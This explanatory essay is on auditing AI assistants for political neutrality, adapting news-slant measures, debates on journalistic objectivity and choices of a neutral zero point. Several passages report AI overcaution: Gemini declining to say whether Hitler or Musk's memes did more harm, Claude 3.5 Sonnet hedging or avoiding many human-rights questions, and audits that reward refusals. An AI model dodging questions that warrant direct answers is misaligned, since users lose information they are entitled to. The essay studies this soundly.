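# Measuring the political neutrality of AI assistants with methods from research on news slant

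## What slant research measures, and how an assistant differs from a newspaper

Political slant is a systematic lean towards one political side in the selection, emphasis or wording of a text, whether or not every statement in it is true. Economists, political scientists and communication researchers have spent two decades developing ways to measure it in newspapers and television news, mostly American. The question of how to measure slant now also arises for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models. These programs learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and then write replies to whatever users type.

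The political scientist Andrew Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), estimates from a survey that one American in five already asks ChatGPT about politics. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, have published tests of their own models' political leanings, and since December 2025 the US government has required the language models it buys to be neutral. Research on news slant offers ways to check claims about a model's neutrality, but each method relies on assumptions about newspapers that may not hold for an assistant.

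### Slant without falsehood

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) invented two newspaper stories about official figures showing US unemployment rising from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent, to show how far two reports can diverge with nothing false in either. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", reports that 200,000 more people are out of work and that the rate has reached 6.3 per cent, and quotes an economist who blames the administration. The other, headlined "Turnaround in Sight", reports that unemployment inched up by just 0.2 per cent, and quotes a stock-market strategist who thinks it is a good time to buy shares. The first story omits the starting rate, so readers cannot see how small the rise was, and the second omits the level of unemployment. Each quotes one respectable authority and leaves out equally respectable ones who would interpret the figures the opposite way.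 The term "slanting" comes from Samuel Hayakawa, who defined it in 1940 as selecting details favourable or unfavourable to the subject.

Real headlines differ in the same way. In July 2012 American employers added 163,000 jobs while the unemployment rate rose to 8.3 per cent, and Memmott (2012) compared the coverage in *Same News, Different Spins*. Fox News led with "Wrong-Way Growth", NBC News wrote that the economy's "job engine revved up", and Reuters put both facts in one line. All three could pass a fact-check, so a test of accuracy cannot replace a test of slant. Stray (2025) likewise argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that requiring an assistant's output to be truthful does not ensure neutrality, because there are many ways to deceive with true facts.

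Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, give the idea a formal shape. An outlet gathers facts *s* about a world whose true state favours either the left or the right, and publishes a report *n*. Its reporting strategy σ is the rule that turns *s* into *n*. Now take a reader who believes that the outlet follows some other rule, σ′, and who interprets each report accordingly. If the outlet in fact follows σ, and this tends to move the reader's beliefs further right than σ′ would have, then σ is biased to the right of σ′. More exactly, for any threshold one cares to name, the reader's probability that the truth favours the right ends up above it at least as often under σ as under σ′. (The two rules must also allow the same set of reports and rank them the same way from left to right.)

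Bias in this sense means the same as slant. In ordinary speech, "bias" also implies an improper motive, which the definition does not require, so "slant" is the safer term for what researchers measure.

The definition covers two different practices. Distortion means reporting something other than the facts the outlet has, or hiding them unnecessarily. Filtering means choosing among facts, or summarising them coarsely, because no report has room for everything. For example, after a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003, only Fox News opened its report with the eight Iraqis captured, only the *New York Times* with the anger of local people, and only Al Jazeera with the civilian corpses in the hospital. Researchers can measure distortion against a truthful report, but they usually have no such baseline for filtering. They can say that one outlet is to the right of another, but can call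 an outlet unbiased only in special cases. According to Gentzkow and colleagues, even a rule of always reporting the average of the facts has no special status.

An assistant that answers "Should the minimum wage rise?" in three hundred words is almost entirely filtering, or selecting which information to include. Its auditor therefore has to choose a zero point, the position on the scale that counts as neutral, and defend the choice, because the data do not determine where that point is.

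### Four ways to measure it

Asking the public whether the news is fair does not settle the question, because the answers differ by party. *The Balanced US Press* (Puglisi and Snyder, 2015) cites a 2008 poll in which 37 per cent of Democrats but only 10 per cent of Republicans said that most reporters were trying to cover the election campaign without bias. Researchers wanted firmer evidence, so they developed three families of measures, alongside the older practice of reading and coding news by hand.

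A citation-based measure computes a slant score from the organisations or outlets that a text cites, so an auditor can use it to see whose experts the text relies on. Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo built the best-known version in 2005 by comparing the think tanks that news outlets mentioned with those that members of Congress cited. Because their scale is based on politicians' citations, the researcher does not have to decide personally which think tanks are on the left.

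A language-based measure scores how closely a text's phrases match those of one party's politicians. For example, American Republicans tend to say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax". In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) used many such phrases to build an index of newspaper slant. A computer can count the phrases, so the method can cover hundreds of outlets. But the index only compares newspapers with one another, and Gentzkow and Shapiro state that it contains no benchmark of "true" or "unbiased" reporting.

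Audience-based measures look at a source's readers instead of its text. Some use data on who reads or shares a source to find out which side likes it enough to choose it. Gentzkow and Shapiro, for example, found that right-leaning newspapers circulate relatively more in postal districts with a higher proportion of Republicans, even within a single local market. Other measures ask readers of different politics to judge what they read, to find out which side they believe it favours. The two approaches can give different results, since a person may buy the only local paper for its sports pages and still dislike its politics.

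Content coding is the older approach. Readers follow written instructions to record what they find in a sample of articles. Wikipedia's *Media bias* lists the three forms that the communication researchers D'Alessio and Allen identified as the most widely studied: gatekeeping bias, in which stories some editors would run never appear; coverage bias, in which one side gets more visibility; and statement bias, in which the text itself favours or attacks someone. A coder can follow an argument and notice that a paragraph presents one side only to rebut it, which a phrase count will miss. Coding by hand is laborious, and Gentzkow and Shapiro note that hand-coded studies have generally covered only a few outlets.

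Other scholars classify the methods differently. Puglisi and Snyder group citation and phrase measures together because both compare the media with politicians. They then add measures of how heavily or how negatively an outlet covers a topic, and measures based on which candidates a newspaper endorses. Puglisi (2016), in *Empirical Studies of Media Bias*, separates explicit from implicit bias and classes comparison, intensity of coverage and tone as implicit. By this division, an assistant that declines to name a preferred candidate has passed only a test for explicit bias. Puglisi and Snyder also criticize most of the earlier work because it locates outlets relative to each other and to politicians but gives no compelling way to locate them relative to the public.

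### Why "unbiased" is not an operational definition

To judge from a score whether an assistant is neutral, we need an operational definition of "neutral", one that states the procedure and the result by which anyone can decide whether an assistant meets it. The idea goes back to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept is synonymous with a set of operations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). That is an extreme theory of meaning, but operational definitions are useful in practice even if one rejects it.

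In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), the statistician W. Edwards Deming used a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool" to show why terms need operational definitions in practice. The label doesn't specify whether the blanket is half wool by weight, and if so at what humidity, or whether the figure applies to this blanket or to the average over a month's production. It also doesn't specify how many samples an inspector must cut, how much they may vary, or whether a blanket could carry the label if its bottom half were wool and its top half something else. Deming's later book *Out of the Crisis*, quoted in Ministry of Testing's *Operational Definition*, describes an operational definition as a test, a criterion for judging its result, and a yes-or-no decision.

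Calling an assistant "unbiased" leaves open which questions count, who words them, whether the result comes from a single run or an average of fifty, and who judges the answers. The label could also fit an assistant that leans left on social issues and equally far right on economic ones, because the two average out to zero. Puglisi and Snyder found roughly that pattern in American newspapers.

The US government's rule for buying language models, set out in the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". It forbids developers to encode partisan judgments intentionally unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The memo sets no list of questions, scoring method or pass mark, and nobody can tell from a sample of answers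 whether a developer intended a political lean. Agencies must collect some documents from the vendor and may ask for more, including results from tests that give the model paired prompts on political topics. Without a set test, two agencies could read the same file on the same model and reach opposite decisions in good faith.

Those decisions matter because a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The Department of Energy's guidance on its own purchasing (2026) describes neutrality as a principle that agencies must enforce. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that OMB gives no specific criteria for the documents and lets vendors evaluate themselves. In OMB's defence, the memo leaves the development of general testing standards outside its scope, so another body could still supply a test. Stray offers one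 possible criterion, which is that opposing sides should approve of an answer equally and as highly as possible.

### What changes when an assistant writes the text

A newspaper leaves a fixed body of text. Gentzkow and Shapiro searched a year's output of 433 American dailies, excluding opinion pieces where possible, and counted phrases. Anyone with access to the same archives can repeat the count. The editors had chosen what to cover before the research began, and the readership was known down to the zip code.

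An assistant has no such archive for an auditor to start from, so a team led by Chalmers University of Technology had to produce its own before Sweden's 2026 election. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes how the researchers gave six models 107 political issues and 77 writing tasks, from analyses to opinion pieces and social media posts. They collected just over 148,000 texts, about three for every combination of model, issue and task. They classified each text as for, against or neutral on the issue as worded, and compared the results with the parties' positions. Other issues or tasks would have produced a different set of texts.

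In the position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) observe that many social scientists start from an existing dataset, whereas people who evaluate generative AI usually have to say which population of outputs they care about and how they will sample from it.

The user's wording also matters. If someone requests a speech against nationalising schools, it would be odd to call the resulting speech slanted. OMB's exemption for judgments prompted by the user reflects this. Auditors mostly want to measure the default response, which is the answer an assistant gives when nobody has told it which side to take or how to balance. But questions have political leanings of their own, and Hall notes that users may expect the answer to mirror them. Answers also change from run to run because, as Hickok explains, language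 models incorporate randomness and can give a thousand different replies to one prompt. Some assistants search the web before they answer, so the same question may draw on different pages next week.

Hall adds that an AI company is closer to an author of this material than a curator, that people treat an assistant more as an adviser than a broadcaster, and that they cannot easily see how it constructed an answer. A single assistant also serves people on all political sides, whereas readers of a partisan newspaper generally know which side it takes.

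Each method loses something different in the move:

- Citation-based measures assume that the writer chose the sources and cites enough of them to count. An assistant may cite nothing. If it has searched the web, a lean in its links may come from the model, from the search engine's ranking or from the question.
- Language-based measures assume that the vocabulary belongs to the writer. A user who asks whether Congress should repeal the death tax has already supplied the partisan phrase, and an answer that repeats it may only be matching the question. A short answer also contains far fewer telling phrases than a year of news.
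- Audience-based measures that rely on readership assume that people sort themselves among outlets by their politics. When both sides use one assistant and each user receives different text, the user base says little about any particular answer. Ratings survive the move better. Hall and colleagues showed answers to a representative sample of Americans and asked whether each was slanted, and which way. Even so, the raters were judging replies to questions that they had not asked.
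- Content coding assumes a body of text that exists independently of the study. Coders can read answers as easily as articles, but the auditor who wrote the questions has helped to make the evidence. Gatekeeping also shrinks, since the user picks the subject; the assistant's selection lies in which considerations it includes, and in whether it answers at all.

### The order of steps in an audit

Wallach and colleagues adapt a scheme from the social sciences that separates a loose background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that put the definition into practice, and the measurements that come out. Keeping the definition apart from the instruments lets people who will never read the scoring code argue about what it ought to measure. For the neutrality of an assistant, the order is roughly this:

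1. Choose which meaning of neutrality to test, where the zero point lies, and how large a lean counts as a failure.
2. Choose the questions, their wordings and the number of repeats, and collect the answers.
3. Score the answers for the sources they cite, the partisanship of their wording and the balance of their arguments.
4. Ask people on opposing sides to judge the answers.
5. Check the measures against one another, and state the result with the conditions under which it holds.

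An auditor should decide at the start how large a lean counts as failing. Deming, discussing wheat and drugs, points out that no two treatments are ever exactly equal, so with enough trials the difference between them will be statistically significant even when it is too small to matter. An auditor who can generate 148,000 texts is therefore likely to find some lean in any assistant. The order of the steps is not rigid, and Wallach and colleagues expect people to go back and revise their definitions because of cost and feasibility. An auditor who does so after seeing the scores should collect fresh answers before announcing a pass.

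## What journalists mean by objectivity, and which meaning to test

Anyone auditing an assistant for neutrality must first choose what neutrality means, a question journalists have argued about for a century under the name "objectivity". An editor who asks for an objective story may want the reporter to keep personal opinions out of it, quote both parties, check the facts, or give each claim only as much weight as the evidence supports. An assistant's answer can meet some of these standards and fail others, so a buyer learns little from the word "objective" until the auditor specifies which one was tested.

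### How the norm arose

The objectivity norm is the professional rule that reporters keep their own views out of the news and verify what they report. It is younger than the American newspaper. In *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, Schudson (2001) finds that colonial printers advocated something similar, but for business reasons. Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1731 that printers cheerfully serve all contending writers who pay them well. Most nineteenth-century papers took a party's side. As late as the 1890s, a typical Republican paper described its own party's rallies as "monster meetings" and often left out the Democrats' rallies.

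Schudson doubts the two explanations historians usually give for the change, that the telegraph rewarded terse factual prose and that publishers wanted to sell to both parties. In a study of campaign coverage in Wisconsin newspapers, the share of stories that came by wire rose from zero in 1852 to 47 per cent in 1880, but measured bias did not fall. Bias fell sharply only over the next four years, as the share rose to 89 per cent, but the 1884 election was unusual because many prominent Republican papers deserted their party's candidate. Partisanship did not lose money either, since William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer led the market with strident papers. Even if the telegraph had changed how reporters wrote, that would not explain why they came to regard impartiality as a duty.

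Schudson's own explanation is that by the 1920s reporters had come to see themselves as a distinct occupation. They wanted some of the prestige of science, and some distance from the press agents who had multiplied around the First World War. Their editors, whose staffs were growing, wanted rules to keep junior reporters in check. At its first convention, the American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted a code under which news reports should be "free from opinion or bias of any kind". In the 1930s publishers used the norm against unions, asking how a reporter who joined one could be objective.

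*Objectivity In Journalism* (Streckfuss, 1990) found hardly any use of "objective" among American editors and journalism teachers before the late 1920s. The few writers who did use it meant that reporters should borrow the methods of science. They had read Freud and seen wartime propaganda work, and they believed that people could not be objective without a strict method. The journalist Walter Lippmann asked in 1920 for reporters who would give a statement no more credibility than it warrants. Streckfuss argues that the word had lost this meaning by the time it became common. The meaning may have changed partly because an editor can spot an opinion, or a missing quotation from the other party, without knowing anything about the subject, while it is much harder to see whether the reporter investigated properly. The history may be more complicated, because *A Test of the News* (Lowery, 2023)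 quotes a 1911 textbook that already calls news writing "objective" in the sense that the writer does not editorialize.

Lippmann also carried out one of the early audits of slant, examining the *New York Times*'s coverage of the Russian Revolution with Charles Merz. They found reports of atrocities that had never happened and at least ninety-one reports that the Bolshevik regime was about to collapse. Because the regime was still in power, anyone could see that these predictions were wrong, an advantage that auditors of political answers usually lack.

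Four meanings come out of this history:

- Detachment: the writer's own opinions stay out of the text.
- Balance: each leading side of a dispute gets a fair hearing.
- Verification: the writer follows a disciplined method for finding out what is true.
- Proportion: each claim or position gets weight according to the evidence for it, or according to how many people hold it.

### The critics

The sociologist Gaye Tuchman watched reporters and editors at work during two years of research. *A objectividade como ritual estratégico* (Tuchman, 1972; the Portuguese edition of "Objectivity as Strategic Ritual") starts with the risks of the job. A reporter works to a deadline, can provoke a libel suit, and answers to a chain of editors who each guess what the next one up will want. When someone complains, the reporter needs a defence that takes little time to prepare. Tuchman found four procedures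 that provide this defence: presenting conflicting claims, adding supporting facts, putting opinions in quotation marks, and placing the most important facts first.

Each of them can fail at its purpose. Suppose a Democratic senator claims that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in building a missile. The reporter can't check this before the deadline, so he asks the Republican defense secretary, who calls it false. The reporter prints both statements and has been "objective", although readers still don't know which is true. Tuchman observed a reporter who thought a federal official had been rude to a delegation. He questioned a clergyman in the delegation until the clergyman used the word "rudeness", which the reporter could then print as someone else's opinion. A reporter who sympathised with a rally against the military draft filled his story about it with quotation marks,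 and his editors praised the story even though they opposed the rally. Another newspaper led its report of the rally with an outbreak of violence, which it could equally well defend as the most important fact.

Tuchman calls such procedures a strategic ritual. She calls them a ritual because they are routines with only a slight or incidental connection to their stated purpose, and strategic because they ward off criticism. She concludes that the procedures are evidence that a reporter tried to be objective but do not show that the reporter succeeded.

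Assistants have close equivalents of these practices. "Supporters argue" and "critics argue" present conflicting claims, links supply supporting facts, and attribution assigns opinions to other people. A grader who counts these features will give high marks to an answer that has all of them and still steers the reader, and training a model to score well on that count may produce more of the features without making its answers fairer. Tuchman also quotes the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's complaint about his own field, that an operational definition of objectivity gives researchers a way to justify calling a finding objective but explains little about what objectivity is. The complaint also applies to audits of assistants, and is a reason to settle the meaning of objectivity before writing the procedure, then look for answers that pass the procedure but plainly violate that meaning.

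The press critic Jay Rosen objects to the pose behind the procedures, in which journalists claim authority by professing to have no view of their own. He calls this "the view from nowhere", a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. According to Stray, Nagel's point is that no one can experience the universe without a perspective. An assistant that says it has no political opinions is making the same claim as these journalists, and an auditor should not count that statement in its favor.

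The reporter Wesley Lowery argued in the *New York Times* in 2020 that journalism treats "the views and inclinations of whiteness" as neutral, in a passage quoted by Press Watch's *Elite media defines neutrality in terms of a white guy* (2020). He says editors try to predict whether a sentence will look objective to a reader they assume is white, and soften whatever that reader might dislike. So newspapers print "officer-involved shooting", a term from police public relations, where "police shooting" would be clearer and more accurate, and "racially charged" where the evidence supports "racist".

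In *On journalistic "objectivity"*, Lowery (2026) says he does not reject objectivity, though many of his opponents thought he did. He argues that news organisations proclaim the standard and then abandon it, and that looking neutral was never part of it. If it is raining in Washington, for example, a reader should not come away feeling neutral about whether the ground is wet. His main remedy is a newsroom staffed by people of different races, religions, regions and political inclinations, because each will notice things that the others miss.

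The argument shows how a zero point can go unnoticed when everyone who checks the text shares it. It does not show where the zero point should be, and a more varied newsroom would still have to choose one. Among Lowery's examples, "police shooting" is more exact by anyone's standard, but calling a politician's remark racist requires a judgment about what racism is, which may be what the two parties dispute. For an assistant, the shared assumptions that matter are those of the people who write its guidelines, rate its answers in training and word the auditor's grading instructions.

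Some editors have stopped using the word "objectivity." Leonard Downie, a former executive editor of the *Washington Post*, and Andrew Heyward drew on more than 75 interviews with news leaders, journalists and other experts for *Beyond Objectivity*, published by the Walter Cronkite School of Journalism and Mass Communication. In the Local Media Association's *Journalistic objectivity has lost its relevance. Maybe that's a good thing* (2023), Heyward describes leaders who contradict themselves by encouraging young reporters to bring their "full selves" and life experience to work, then struggling to write rules on social media and political activity that will protect the newsroom's credibility. Downie and Heyward's recommendations include going beyond accuracy to truth, showing readers how the work was done, and agreeing on a set of core values. Their interviews are good evidence that the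 profession no longer agrees on what objectivity means, but weaker evidence about what readers want, since most of the people interviewed produce news for a living.

### How well the defences answer

Martin Baron ran the *Washington Post* from 2013 to 2021, and Lowery twice worked for him. Baron's *We want objective judges and doctors. Why not journalists too?* defends objectivity, an idea he knew was unpopular in his profession. In the speech behind that essay, as CommonWealth Beacon reports it, he said objectivity lies in the method of reporting, not in the journalist. He said reporters should ask questions, listen to the answers with an open mind, establish the facts and put them in context. He added that most of the public expects objectivity of journalists, as it does of judges and doctors, and that dismissing the expectation is arrogant. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Warning for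 journalists* (2024), he told an audience at Harvard that some reporters think they know the answers before they start.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that objectivity is a sham because reporters have opinions, since Lippmann began from the fact that they do. It is a weaker reply to Tuchman, who was writing about method. Her reporters followed a method, but it did little to establish whether the missiles existed. The reply also only partly answers Lowery. The New Republic's *The Blind Spots in Marty Baron's Case for Objectivity* points out that Baron lists criticisms of what newsrooms do and then defends the ideals they are supposed to follow, which hardly anyone disputes.

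The comparison with judges and doctors has limits too. A judge applies a law that someone else wrote, and a higher court can review the decision. A doctor often learns later whether the diagnosis was right. No court or later result can correct the part of an answer to "Should the minimum wage rise?" that depends on values, so a sound method can constrain the answer's factual claims without determining its recommendation.

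In Liberties (2023), the historian David Greenberg defends objectivity by its results. He argues that news agencies that tried to report without political bias gave a divided country facts it could rely on, both when Donald Trump claimed that the 2020 election had been stolen and during the coronavirus pandemic. Lowery would accept this as an argument for verification. But by Lowery's account, Greenberg thinks objectivity has two components, a methodical process and a product that the audience will perceive as truthful. Lowery rejects the second because the truth is often unpopular. The same disagreement affects any audit that asks the public to judge answers, since people may mark an answer down for slant because they dislike an accurate fact in it.

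### Consensus, controversy and false balance

Reporters apply the objectivity norm only to some subjects. In a 1986 book on coverage of the Vietnam War, the media scholar Daniel Hallin divided the subjects of news into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists assume that everyone agrees and feel free to celebrate or condemn. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes election campaigns and most legislation, they practise detachment and balance. In the sphere of deviance, they treat a view as unworthy of a hearing and ignore, expose or mock it. Schudson gives the sports page as an example of consensus. Readers of a Chicago paper would find it treacherous if it covered a visiting basketball team as warmly as the Chicago Bulls.

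Journalists have to judge which sphere a subject belongs to, and they can get it wrong. Tuchman describes how the young John F. Kennedy reported from Britain in 1945 that Winston Churchill's party would lose the coming election. His employer, Hearst's news service, told him he was out of his mind, since everyone knew that a popular wartime leader would win, but Churchill lost. At the newspaper Tuchman studied, an editor struck out a statement that President Lyndon Johnson was getting scared during the 1968 New Hampshire primary, because a sitting president controls his party. Johnson withdrew from the race soon afterwards.

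False balance is the error of presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Fox News' *Journalists reject objectivity as an 'outmoded,' 'failed concept'* quotes Downie and Heyward calling it "a dangerous trap" in covering climate change. AI assistants make the same error. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had done society more harm. Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person must decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but Hall draws the general lesson that a model has to detect when the evidence is overwhelming and state this in its answer.

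A ban on false balance can produce the opposite error, in which an assistant says that an ongoing dispute is settled. The auditor must therefore decide which questions count as settled when choosing what to ask. A rule that demands balance can also discourage discussion of controversial subjects. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views on them. Hall reports that, according to critics, many stations avoided such subjects so that they would not have to give airtime to all comers. An auditor who penalises unbalanced answers but ignores refusals gives developers the same incentive to have their assistants avoid controversy.

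### Two standards in daily use

The BBC and Wikipedia both build proportion into their rules, in different ways. The BBC requires "due" impartiality, which means adequate and appropriate to the output, given its subject, its type and what the audience is likely to expect. This does not oblige the BBC to give every view equal time, or to stay detached from basic democratic principles such as the right to vote. The rule lets editors avoid false balance, but it also leaves much to their judgment, so two auditors applying "due" to the same answer could easily disagree.

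Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy tells editors to represent every significant view that reliable sources have published, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. An outsider can try to check this by comparing an article with the sources, though much of the argument is then about which sources are reliable. Stray quotes another test from the policy: whether all the major participants in a dispute, even if they disagree with one another, can "agree that their views are presented accurately" and as completely as the context permits. His own definition, based on the approval of opposing sides, turns this test into a survey.

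Both standards have to be adapted for an assistant. Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article sees the same text, and anyone who finds it unfair can dispute it in public. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, and people on the other side of the issue never see it. Stray adds that deciding which views are too marginal to include is harder for AI because it is more personal than an encyclopedia.

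### Four requirements that an answer can pass or fail

Each meaning of objectivity yields a different test. These are versions for the question "Should the minimum wage rise?"

| Meaning | An answer passes if | It fails if, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Detachment | a reader cannot tell which outcome the assistant prefers | it ends by calling a modest rise sensible |
| Balance | it gives each main position its best reasons, with similar space and care | supporters get four reasons, while opponents get one and a rebuttal |
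| Verification | a checker can trace every factual claim to a source that supports it, with the same degree of confidence | it reports a disputed estimate of job losses as settled |
| Proportion | each factual claim gets weight according to the evidence, and no widely held position is missing | it sets one outlying study level with a large body of research |

The same answer can pass a test for one meaning of objectivity and fail a test for another. "The research on this is divided" passes a test of detachment, but fails a test of verification if the research is not divided. An answer that gives equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism passes a test of balance but fails a test of proportion. A refusal is detached and contains no false statement, so an auditor who tests only for detachment and false statements will reward refusals. An auditor who tests for proportion must also choose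 whether weight should follow evidence or public support, which may favor opposite sides.

For a general-purpose assistant, the best choice is to split a question into a factual part and a part about values. On the factual part, such as how past minimum-wage rises affected employment, the auditor should test verification and require weight in proportion to the evidence. On the part about values, such as how to trade higher pay for some workers against lost jobs for others, evidence cannot rank the positions, so the auditor should test balance among those that many people hold. Detachment is also worth recording because a stated preference is easy to detect, but an answer that states no preference can still favor one side through the material it selects.

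### Whether neutrality is possible at all

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that political neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, is impossible for anyone, including an AI assistant. They argue that the ideal itself affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility, that the midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and that declining to act favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can confirm that another's intentions are neutral, because nobody can fully know them, and neutrality of effect is hard to evaluate because effects are uncertain. People with biases also produce and select the training data, and a model whose answers are neutral on average may still give a biased answer on any particular occasion.

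They answer their own argument by citing the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight approximations of neutrality. In the table, *M(x)* is system *M*'s output for prompt *x*, and *k* is a threshold that someone has to set.

| Approximation | Formal condition | What it means in use | A cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | *M(x)* is empty | The assistant declines to answer | Frustrates users, and may withhold something they need, such as what their rights are |
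| Avoidance | *M(x)* lies further than *k* from the answer the user wants | It offers related information instead | Can confuse, and a bare fact such as current spending may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | *M(x)* contains all *m* reasonable viewpoints | It sets out every reasonable view | Someone must define "reasonable"; risks length and false balance |
| Output transparency | *M(x)* contains biased outputs, each with a description of its bias | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The slanted content can still persuade |
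| Uniform neutrality | *M(x)* is about the same whatever the system knows about the user | Users in Texas and California get the same answer | No personalisation; the shared answer may itself lean |
| Reflective neutrality | A user with bias *j* gets a system with bias *j* | It mirrors the user's politics | May entrench what the user already believes |
| System transparency | The developer publishes a description of the system's bias | Users read the description and choose a system | Known bias still influences people |
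| Neutrality through diversity | The variance of *M(x)* across all systems exceeds *k* | Many systems lean in different ways | Users meet contradictory answers, and some systems may be unsafe |

The first four approximations apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to the entire market. The name "approximation" is slightly misleading because it suggests that all eight are versions of the same ideal. But behaviour that satisfies uniform neutrality violates reflective neutrality, and vice versa. Raz's point about degree holds within a single criterion. For example, an auditor can say that one assistant treats users in Texas and California more alike than another does without knowing what perfect neutrality would look like.

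Fisher and colleagues also tested which of the four answer-level techniques current models used. Their prompts included 44 questions about voting procedure, 48 based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and 150 political opinion questions, each in 20 wordings. They decided in advance how a model should answer each category, for example by answering voting questions plainly and using reasonable pluralism for opinion questions. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3 per cent of the opinion questions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it on about 21 per cent, and Meta's Llama 3.3 on 8 per cent.

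The human rights questions are more revealing. The researchers had placed these rights in what Hallin would call the sphere of consensus and wanted direct answers. GPT-4o gave a direct answer 64.6 per cent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered a range of viewpoints on 68.8 per cent of the questions and avoided another 16.7 per cent. Whether Claude's responses were too cautious or properly neutral depends on who decided what counts as consensus.

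These figures support little more than broad contrasts between models that have since been replaced. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and when two people checked 15 outputs from each set of questions, the agreement rate was 75 per cent. The label "reasonable pluralism" also records whether an answer contained several views, which is the kind of visible feature Tuchman warned about, but not whether it stated each view fairly.

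The arguments for impossibility apply to some requirements more than others. The point about inaction is a reason not to count refusals as neutral, and the point about intentions is a reason to doubt the federal purchasing rule, which depends on what a developer meant to do. None of the arguments undermines verification, since a claim about past employment can be right or wrong whatever the politics of the person checking it. The argument about the midpoint is most serious for balance and proportion, because an auditor who tests either one compares an answer with a division of space and weight that is treated as even, and has to be able to explain where that division came from.

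## Choosing the point that counts as neutral

Calling an answer neutral implies knowing where the middle is, but most measures of slant, including Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase index, only rank texts against one another. If an auditor ranks five assistants from left to right, the middle one may be neutral, or all five may lean the same way. Audience data have a similar limit. Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) point out in *Fair and Balanced?* that two outlets that differ only slightly can still split the public along party lines if people choose the one nearer their own views.

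The zero point on a scale need not be neutral. Puglisi and Snyder computed a phrase score that equals zero when a newspaper uses Republican and Democratic phrases equally often. They warn against treating zero as neutral, because Republicans controlled Congress in the years they studied and a neutral paper might well have quoted the majority more. Budak and colleagues had people rate how favourable each article was to each party, then averaged the two ratings. An article equally harsh on both parties scores zero, but an accurate report of a scandal in one party probably won't. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize studies that give AI models political quizzes and report how far their scores are from zero, since nobody has argued that a quiz's zero is neutral.

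A neutrality test therefore needs a neutral point from somewhere else. The main candidates are the centre of a legislature, the median voter, the weight of evidence, equal treatment of mirrored requests, equal approval by opposing sides and, for summaries, the source article.

### The centre of the legislature

In *A Measure of Media Bias*, Groseclose and Milyo gave 20 American news outlets an adjusted ADA score. The score measures how liberal a legislator is, from roughly 0 to 100, based on votes rated by the pressure group Americans for Democratic Action and adjusted to be comparable over time. Each outlet gets the score of a legislator who would cite the same mix of think tanks. To say whether an outlet was left or right of centre, Groseclose and Milyo also had to define the centre, which they admit is "a little more arbitrary" than comparing outlets with politicians.

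"A Measure of Media Bias" estimates the position of the centrist American voter by averaging the scores of members of Congress for 1995 to 1999, with two corrections. It adds imaginary members for Washington, D.C., which has no voting members in Congress, and gives them the most liberal score of each year. It also weights senators by state population, because small states tend to be more conservative and have as many senators as large ones. The averages were 49.94 for the Senate and 50.18 for the House, and the paper sets the centre at 50.1.

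Two other methods gave similar results. One estimated a score of 48.4 for a legislator whose district voted exactly as the country did. The other took the midpoint between the median scores in the two chambers, which was 49.4. But the medians were far apart, at 58.2 in the Senate and 40.6 in the House, so a text that scored 50 would have been to the right of the median senator and to the left of the median representative.

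The choice of decade made more difference. The Congresses of 1975 to 1994 were more liberal, with a centre of 54.0. Eighteen of the 20 outlets were left of centre by either standard. But when the same coverage was measured against the older centre, Fox News' *Special Report* fell from fifth most centrist outlet to fifteenth, and the *Washington Times* from tenth to seventeenth.

Anyone can recompute a centre based on a legislature, because its members leave a public record of votes and speeches, but that centre applies only to one country at one time. Groseclose and Milyo concede that Joe Lieberman, a Democrat who was left of centre in the Senate, might look centrist or even right-leaning beside the world's population. They chose American opinion as their reference because the outlets' customers were mainly American, but an assistant sold worldwide has no such home audience.

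### Assistants compared with legislators

Several research teams have placed AI models on the same scales as politicians. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. They used these votes to estimate each model's position on the economic and cultural scales that political scientists use for parties. The cultural scale runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist.

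The models landed close to the progressive parties in Norway, and between the moderate left and the centre in Spain. In the Netherlands, they matched the centre-left on economics. On culture, they were much more traditional than the Dutch progressive parties and closer to the Christian Democrats. The models were small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their exact positions matter little now. The motions also differed between countries, so differences between the parties may not explain the whole shift. Still, an auditor who called such a model "centre-left" would need to specify the country.

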